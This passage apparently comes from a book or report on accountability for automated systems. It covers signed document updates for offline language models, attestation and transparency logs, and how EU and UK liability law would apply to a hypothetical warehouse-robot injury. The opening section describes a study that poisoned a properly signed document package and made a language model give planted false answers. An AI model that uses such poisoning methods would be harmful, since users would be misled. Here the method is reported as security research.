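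A device without internet access still needs new information, so the researchers also tested signed packages of documents. A *digital signature* shows who approved a file and that nobody has changed it since. A check of the signature and files took about 4.5 milliseconds but accepted six of nine faulty packages, including an expired one and one signed with a withdrawn key. A stricter check took about the same time and rejected all nine, after the researchers fixed a flaw in its first version.

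Then they added false passages to a package and signed it properly, and the package passed every security check. The medium model had answered 30 targeted questions correctly before the update, but afterwards it got none right and gave the planted answer to 14. A log could help an investigator trace those answers to the false passages, but only after someone had noticed that the answers were wrong.

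The study used one device, one family of models and one set of English questions, so its percentages may not apply elsewhere. The researchers also blocked the network with software and kept the signing key on the same device, which is less secure than a real isolated installation. The finding about false passages applies more broadly, because signing a document does not make it true.

### Attestation and transparency logs

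Two other techniques let outsiders check a device or its software without reading the owner's data. With *remote attestation*, an outsider can check which software a distant device has loaded. The manufacturer puts a chip with a secret key inside the device. When the device starts, it calculates a cryptographic hash of each program before running it, and the chip stores the results. The outsider sends a random number, which the chip signs together with the stored hashes so that the device cannot reuse an old reply. The outsider then compares the hashes with those of approved software.

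Knight Capital's eighth server would have failed this test because it did not have the new code, but Boeing's MCAS would have passed, since the aircraft were running the software Boeing had approved. Attestation shows that a device loaded certain software, not that the software is safe, that the device's sensors are accurate or that nobody broke into the device later. The outsider also has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

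A *transparency log* is a public list that its operator can add to but cannot secretly rewrite. The operator hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until only one hash remains. Changing any earlier entry would change this final hash. To prove that an entry is in a list of a million, the operator needs to supply only about 20 hashes, because halving a million 20 times leaves about one. Outsiders must compare the final hashes they receive, or the operator could show different lists to different people. Browsers such as Chrome and Safari already require website certificates to appear in such logs, so a website's owner can spot a certificate that someone else obtained in its name.

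Apple planned to publish its root hashes on its own website. An independent log would have kept every version, so Apple could not have quietly replaced one. A log can prove that an entry was public at a certain time and has not changed since, but not that the entry is correct, so it could not have shown what the listed images depicted.

In 2024 Apple combined both techniques in Private Cloud Compute, a group of servers for AI requests too demanding for a phone. An iPhone sends a request only to servers that attest to running software listed in a public log, which outside researchers can inspect. Unlike the 2021 plan, in which Apple's software would have checked the customer's photos, this system has the customer's phone check Apple's servers.

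These techniques could also make private logs more useful as evidence. A device running a local language model could keep its log private and publish only a hash of each day's entries, with a random number mixed in so nobody could guess the contents. If the model's advice later injured someone, a court could check whether anyone had altered the owner's log by comparing it with the published hash. The owner could still destroy the log, but the hash would show that it had existed. Attestation could show that the device had loaded approved logging software, but a manufacturer could use the same check to refuse service to anyone who modifies their device, including the patients who built their own insulin systems.

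## European Union law applied to one robot injury

A tamper-proof log is of little use to an injured person who has no right to see it. In the European Union, new laws determine what records a machine must keep, who may read them, and what a court should conclude if they are missing. No court has yet applied the newest of these laws to a device that decides faster than a person, so this section uses a hypothetical accident to show how they would work together.

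Suppose a Japanese company makes robots that carry goods around warehouses. A Dutch company imports one, and a Spanish warehouse buys it in March 2028. The robot's person detector learned from examples to recognise people in camera images, and it keeps adjusting to the lighting where it works. It examines a new image every tenth of a second, and the robot brakes if the detector finds a person. In June the maker updates the software over the internet. On 10 October 2028 a worker steps out from behind a rack, 1.2 metres ahead of the robot, which is travelling at 2 metres a second. The detector misses her in three images and recognises her in the fourth. The loaded robot, which weighs half a tonne, hits her and breaks her leg.

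Braking slows the robot by 2.5 metres per second every second, so it needs 0.8 metres to stop. To avoid her, it had to start braking within 0.2 seconds, so the system had two chances to detect her.

| What starts the braking | Time after she appears | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The detector, in its first image | 0.1 seconds | The robot stops 20 centimetres short |
| A person watching that spot with a finger on the stop button | 0.25 seconds | It hits her at 0.7 metres a second |
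| The detector, in its fourth image (the imagined accident) | 0.4 seconds | It hits her at 1.4 metres a second |
| A supervisor who first has to notice the danger | 1 second | It hits her at full speed before the supervisor acts |

### How the AI Act came to apply indirectly

The AI Act covers any company that sells an AI system in the EU, wherever that company is based. It also covers importers and the businesses that use the system in the EU, which the Act calls deployers. Until July 2026, its rules for high-risk systems were due to apply directly to all three companies in this case.

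The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk AI in products by a year, to 2 August 2028, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It also moved machinery to the part of the AI Act that covers products such as cars. Only a few of the Act's articles apply directly to these products, including the test for what counts as high-risk. By the same date, the European Commission must write most of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into the rules for machinery.

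*Digital Omnibus on AI*, by KAN, a German body that works on occupational safety standards, notes that the change for machinery was contentious for a long time and came at short notice. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) gives the vote on the whole package as 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, says the main benefit is that, in principle, a manufacturer will no longer need separate assessments for the AI component and the complete machine.

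A single assessment makes sense for this robot, because nobody can judge the detector without knowing the robot's speed and brakes. A decision time of a tenth of a second is fast enough at 2 metres a second and might be too slow at 4. The timetable is riskier, because the Omnibus contains no fallback. If the Commission is late, or if the Parliament or the governments object to its draft, high-risk machinery will have neither the AI Act's requirements nor their replacement.

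This robot went on sale five months before the deadline, so the new requirements would probably not cover it. The AI Act has a broader exemption for systems it regulates directly. A company that has lawfully sold one unit of a model before the rules start can keep selling that model under the old rules until it significantly changes the design. The Omnibus does not settle whether the machinery rules will contain the same exemption. If they do, warehouses could still be buying new robots of this model in 2035 that are exempt from the requirements.

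### When a person detector counts as high-risk

AI inside a product is high-risk under the AI Act if it is a *safety component* (or the whole product) and the product must be assessed by an outside body before sale. The Omnibus defines a safety component as one intended to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or one whose failure would endanger them. Software used solely for convenience or efficiency does not count. A maker should not be able to use this exclusion by describing its detector as a way to prevent traffic jams between robots, because a system whose failure would endanger people is a safety component whatever the maker calls it.

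The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), determines whether the robot needs outside assessment. It applies from 20 January 2027. EU law calls this kind of certification *conformity assessment*. Manufacturers carry it out themselves for most machines, but must use a notified body, as makers of insulin pumps do in Europe, for machine-learning systems that perform safety functions and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The robot's detector belongs in this category because it adjusts itself in use. The notified body would examine the detector and the systems connected with it, but would not have to certify the rest of the robot.

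The Machinery Regulation does not define "self-evolving", so if the maker had trained the detector in Japan and locked it before sale, it could argue that the detector does not evolve. If that argument succeeded, a supplier selling such a detector as a separate device could avoid outside assessment by following recognised European standards, once suitable ones exist. A maker that built the detector into its own robot might not need an outside assessment at all, in which case the detector might not be high-risk either.

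Software that changes after sale deserves stricter treatment, but a fixed detector can also miss a person, and its maker cannot find the reason by reading the code. The Commission should at least define the term before 2028. Otherwise, manufacturers with similar robots will choose different procedures, each with a plausible legal argument.

### What effective oversight can mean in 0.2 seconds

Article 14 of the AI Act, one of the articles the Commission must carry over, requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them during use. Overseers should be able to understand the system's limits, resist automation bias, override its output and stop it. The measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the way people use it, so Article 14 does not require that somebody be able to prevent each harmful decision. No robot with a time budget of 0.2 seconds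 could meet that requirement, and neither could automatic emergency braking.

The Machinery Regulation takes more account of the limits of human attention. Manufacturers must first remove hazards where they can, then add protective devices, and only then rely on warnings and training. An emergency stop may back up other protection but not replace it. Manufacturers should also avoid designs that require someone to concentrate for long periods while monitoring a machine, which rules out much of what Tesla asked its drivers to do.

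Pre-set limits protect the worker better than a stop button. A self-evolving machine must stay within its defined task and space and must not be able to change its own settings in ways that could create a hazard. The simplest limit is on speed. Halving the robot's speed to 1 metre a second cuts its stopping distance to 0.2 metres and raises the time budget from 0.2 seconds to 1 second. The detector then has ten chances to spot the worker instead of two, so detection on the fourth image would have been early enough.

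The Regulation also requires a protective device to stop the machine, or prevent it from starting, if one of the device's components fails. This protects people when a camera breaks, but not when the camera works and the software classifies a person as a cardboard box.

Effective oversight of this robot would therefore mostly mean deciding where it may go, how fast, and when to take it out of service. Suppose its log contained 40 late detections in September, all harmless because nobody was close enough to be hurt. A supervisor who read the log on 1 October could have slowed the robots down nine days before the accident. If nobody read it, or the person who did had no authority to slow the robots, the oversight was ineffective, even if the warehouse had many stop buttons.

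Article 26 of the AI Act gives this work to deployers. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, monitor the system, keep the logs they control for at least six months, and tell workers before using a high-risk system in their workplace. But the Omnibus does not list Article 26 among the provisions that the Commission must incorporate into the machinery rules, which mainly bind manufacturers, importers and distributors. Workplace safety law requires the warehouse to assess risks and train its staff, but it does not specifically require anyone to keep or read a robot's decision log. This looks like the most serious gap in the new arrangement, because the warehouse is the only one of the three companies with people on site.

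The list includes makers' duties to monitor products and report accidents. Article 72 requires makers to collect and analyse data on how a system performs after sale, and the Commission must publish guidance with a template plan by 2 September 2027. Article 73 generally gives makers up to 15 days to report a serious incident after learning of it, and less if someone has died. Until those provisions apply to machinery, the Machinery Regulation requires a maker to alert the authorities immediately if it has reason to believe that a machine does not comply with the rules and is dangerous. A maker convinced that its robot had worked as designed could therefore leave the broken leg unreported.

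### The records and how long they last

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (Article 12), and makers to keep any logs they control for at least six months (Article 19). The Machinery Regulation's own recording duties would already apply to this robot. Machines must be able to keep a record of interventions and of each version of the safety software for five years after it is uploaded. For self-evolving systems, data on safety-related decisions must be kept for one year. The table compares these periods with the time the worker has to bring a defective-product claim.

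| Record or deadline | Minimum period | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Logs under the AI Act, if its rules covered the robot | 6 months | April 2029 |
| Data on the detector's decisions | 1 year after collection | October 2029 |
| Time to start a claim | 3 years after she knew, or should have known, of the harm, the defect and the company liable | October 2031 at the earliest |
| Record of the June software update | 5 years after upload | June 2033 |
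| The maker's technical documentation | 10 years after sale | March 2038 |

The most useful record may therefore disappear two years before her time to sue runs out. The record of software versions lasts longer, but it would show only that the robot was running the June version, not how the detector had adjusted itself since. To find out why the detector missed her, an investigator would want to run it on the same three images, exactly as it was on 10 October, but it may have changed many times by the time she sues. The one-year duty covers "data on the safety related decision-making process", and it is unclear whether that includes a copy of the detector. A maker that wanted to defend its robot would be wise to save a copy after every injury.

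Under the Regulation, both kinds of record exist "exclusively" to show that the machine complies with the rules when a national authority makes a reasoned request, so a maker could argue that an injured worker has no right to them. The restriction probably has a good purpose, since an employer could otherwise use a year of camera data to check how often people took breaks. It seems better to read it as limiting routine use, not the power of a court, but no court has decided the point. The Regulation also leaves unclear whether the maker or the warehouse has to store the data.

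The authorities have an easier route, because they can demand the maker's technical documentation and, where they need it to check compliance, the source code. Before sale, the Dutch importer must check that the maker has carried out the right assessment. It must also put its own name and address on the robot, the packaging or the accompanying papers, and make sure the authorities can obtain the documentation. Spanish inspectors therefore have a company inside the EU to deal with, much as American regulators rely on the broker that gives a foreign fund access to an exchange.

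### Whom the worker can sue

She would probably receive social security benefits first, without having to prove that anyone was careless. If the accident happened because the warehouse broke safety rules, Spanish law increases those benefits by 30% to 50% at the employer's expense. She may also sue the warehouse for negligence. These routes do little to show what was wrong with the detector.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, lets her claim against the companies that supplied the robot. It covers products first sold after 8 December 2026. Before a correction in May 2026, it said after 9 December, while the old directive covered only products sold before that date, so neither would have applied to a product first sold on 9 December.

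Liability is strict, but she still has to prove a defect, her injury and the link between them. The Directive expressly counts software as a product, whether it is inside a machine or sold separately. It excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity, such as the volunteers' code in home-made insulin systems. A company that builds such software into a commercial robot is still liable for the robot.

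The June update matters because manufacturers could traditionally defend themselves by showing that a defect arose after sale. Under the Directive, that defence fails if the defect came from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control, and a manufacturer that can supply updates has that control. The recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before a law's articles) extend this to machine-learning algorithms, according to the Council of the EU's published text. The robot's maker therefore could not escape liability by proving that the detector worked in March and learned its mistake in August. Unlike the FDA's pre-approval of changes to insulin pumps, which concerns permission to change a product, this rule makes the manufacturer liable if the change goes wrong.

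If the warehouse had refused to install the June update, the maker's liability would depend on whether the robot was already defective when it was sold. If it was, the maker would owe the worker full compensation, because her own fault could reduce its liability but someone else's carelessness could not. If the only defect was the missing update, the maker could argue that installing it was beyond its control.

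She can sue the Japanese maker, the Dutch importer, the supplier of the detector if another company made it, and any representative the maker has formally appointed in the EU. If there were no importer or representative, a company that stored and dispatched the robot could be liable instead. A distributor becomes liable if no liable company in the EU can be identified and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of her request. Each liable company can owe her the full amount, and none can exclude its liability by contract.

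The importer is the most practical party to sue. Because the injury happened in Spain, the injured woman can sue there, and the Netherlands must enforce the judgment. She could probably also sue the maker in Spain, but a Japanese court would have to recognise the judgment before she could collect from the maker's assets in Japan. If the importer pays her, the Directive leaves any claim for reimbursement from the maker to national law. Importers therefore have good reason to demand insurance, or access to logs, before they agree to sell a foreign robot.

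### Whether one missed person makes a robot defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, the product's ability to keep learning and, if its purpose is to prevent harm, any failure to prevent it. A person detector clearly has that purpose. The maker would reply that no detector is perfect and that a single miss is bad luck, not a defect.

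The error rate would help decide this. Suppose the detector misses someone in three consecutive images once in a million encounters. If 10,000 robots each meet people 100 times a day, that would happen about once a day. Many of those misses would be harmless because the person was far enough away, but a fleet whose misses seriously injured even one worker a month would be hard to defend. A court would therefore need records from other robots as well as from the one that hit her.

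Evidence about a whole fleet has helped claimants before. The EU's Court of Justice held in a 2015 case about pacemakers and implanted defibrillators that a court may treat a device as defective if it belongs to a group with a potential defect, without proof that the device itself has the defect. The judges stressed how completely patients depend on such implants, so the ruling may not extend to warehouse robots.

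### If the log exists, is missing or is withheld

Under the Directive, a claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. A security video, a witness and a hospital report should be enough here. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who may attend a hearing. It can also order the company to present the evidence in an understandable form, since the worker could learn very little from a file with millions of numbers from the detector.

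| What happened to the log | Effect on her claim against the maker |
|---|---|
| It shows three missed images | She has direct evidence of a defect, and the times show that recognising her in either of the first two images would have prevented the collision |
| It shows that the robot recognised her at once, but an excessive load slowed its braking | The claim becomes much weaker, and the evidence points to the warehouse |
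| The maker has it and does not disclose it | The court must presume that the robot was defective |
| The robot kept no log, although the law required one | The court should presume that the robot was defective |
| The robot kept no log, and the law did not require one | She needs another reason for a presumption, such as an obvious malfunction |
| Only the warehouse has it | The disclosure rules for defendants do not reach it, so she depends on Spanish procedure |

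A defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. Even so, the presumptions might have changed the dispute over Tesla's missing crash data, in which the plaintiffs could not prove intent. The Directive does not mention intent, so a careless search could be enough for a presumption. However, the plaintiffs did have the data before the trial, and a European court might decide that disclosing it late still counted.

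The duty covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal. If the worker sues the importer alone, it can say that the log is on a server in Japan that it cannot access. She should therefore sue the maker too, even if she expects the importer to pay. She should also act quickly, because if the maker deletes the data after a year, as the machinery rules allow, it can say in 2030 that it has nothing left to disclose. Spanish courts can order people to preserve evidence before a lawsuit starts.

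The question is harder if the robot never kept a log. The Directive presumes that a product is defective when it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to protect against the kind of harm that occurred. The maker could argue that a logging requirement is not such a rule, because a missing recorder does not cause physical injury. However, the recitals in the Council of the EU's text specifically include products that lack a legally required means of logging. Recitals only guide interpretation, and the worker would still have to connect the defect with her injury. Courts presume that connection when the harm is typical of the defect. A broken leg is typical of a faulty person detector but not of a faulty recorder, so she would want the court to presume that the detector was faulty.

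If the maker had fixed the detector before sale, the duty to record its decisions might not apply, and a missing log would create no presumption. She could then argue that driving into a person in plain view is an obvious malfunction. She could also rely on a rule for complex products, under which the court must presume a defect if she shows that one is likely and that proving the case would be excessively difficult despite the disclosure of evidence. The recitals mention machine learning as a possible source of difficulty, and she would not have to explain how the AI system works.

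### What industry and claimants object to

Industry associations argued during the negotiations that these presumptions come close to reversing the burden of proof. They have a point about complex products, because almost any claim about a learned detector involves technical difficulty, and a manufacturer may be unable to prove its software worked properly on a particular morning, especially if the detector has changed since. Manufacturers also worry that disclosure will reveal their secrets to competitors, and that the cost of defending claims will burden small software companies most. The Directive partly addresses the last concern by allowing the robot's maker to agree not to recover compensation from a small software supplier.

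The presumptions still seem justified, because the worker has to show that a defect is likely before she can benefit from the rule for complex products, and the maker decides what the robot records. Keeping good data for three years instead of one costs the maker little and gives it a much better chance of rebutting the presumption. The presumptions therefore give the maker a financial reason to keep that data for three years, which the machinery rules do not require.

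Consumer organisations wanted the burden of proof to shift to manufacturers outright. They point out that disclosure helps only people who can afford to start a case, and that a claimant may not know which records to request. They also have a serious concern about the *development risk defence*, under which a manufacturer is not liable if the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available while it controlled the product could not have revealed the defect. If the maker argues that no test could have predicted this particular error, the argument should usually fail, because engineers have long known that learned detectors miss people in unusual light or postures. If courts accepted the argument for every unexpected error, Matthias's responsibility gap would apply to compensation as well as blame.

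### What remains national

In principle, member states may not make their product liability laws stricter or weaker than the Directive. But they can keep existing exceptions to the development risk defence if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026, and can add new ones for specific kinds of product if the public interest justifies them. Under the old directive, Spain excluded the defence only for medicines and food, while Finland and Luxembourg did not allow it at all. If those rules continue, a worker in Luxembourg could win compensation for a defect that nobody could have discovered, while a worker in Spain injured in the same way by the same robot could not.

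The deadline for turning the Directive into national law is also 9 December 2026. If a country misses it, an injured person cannot normally enforce the Directive itself against a private company. Judges must interpret existing national law in line with the Directive as far as they can, but they cannot always create a new presumption that way. The injured person might then have to bring a second lawsuit, against the state, for failing to implement the Directive on time.

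National law also governs disclosure of evidence before a lawsuit, disclosure by third parties, and penalties for refusing to disclose. Here, the third party may be the warehouse. Spanish judges can order a third party to produce a document if it matters to the judgment. In another country, the same worker might find it easier or harder to get this evidence.

The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in September 2022, would have reduced these differences. It covered negligence claims, including those against businesses that use AI. Courts could have ordered the provider or user of a high-risk system to disclose evidence and, if it refused, presumed that it had breached its duty of care. In some cases they could also have presumed that the breach caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no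 prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. Businesses had argued that the AI Act and the new product liability rules were enough.

Those rules may be enough for the worker's claim against the maker, but not for a claim that the warehouse ignored 40 late detections. The withdrawal leaves that second claim to national law, and the Omnibus leaves the AI Act's duties for deployers out of the machinery rules. Together, these decisions make it harder to hold an employer responsible for how it uses a robot, even though the employer chooses the speed, the routes and who reads the log.

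### The same robot in Britain

If the robot had injured someone in Leeds, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 would apply instead. It also imposes strict liability on producers and importers, but it was written when products rarely changed after sale. The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that the Act covers physical products, and that the Law Commission, which recommends reforms to the law of England and Wales, is considering whether to include downloadable software and the destruction of data. A robot with software inside it is clearly a physical product. The June update complicates a claim because a producer has a defence if the defect did not exist when it supplied the product. The maker could argue that it supplied a safe robot in March and that the Act does not cover an update sent over the internet three months later.

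The Law Commission opened a consultation on reform in October 2026. *Product liability* describes its proposals to keep the existing defences but update them for digital products. The new wording of the defence about the time of supply will matter most for devices like this robot. The Commission also proposes to restart the *long-stop*, the final deadline for a claim, when a producer substantially modifies a product. The deadline is now ten years after supply. Under the proposal, if the maker rebuilt the robot's control system in 2035, people could claim until 2045. For harm that takes a long time to appear, the limit would be 25 years, as in the Directive.

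A 1969 law gives British workers an advantage that the EU directive does not. If defective equipment supplied by an employer injures an employee, and someone else's fault caused the defect, courts treat the employer as negligent too. The worker in Leeds could sue the warehouse, which must carry insurance for such claims, and leave her employer to pursue the maker in Japan. She would still have to show that somebody was at fault for the detector's mistake, so she would need the log as much as the worker in Spain does.
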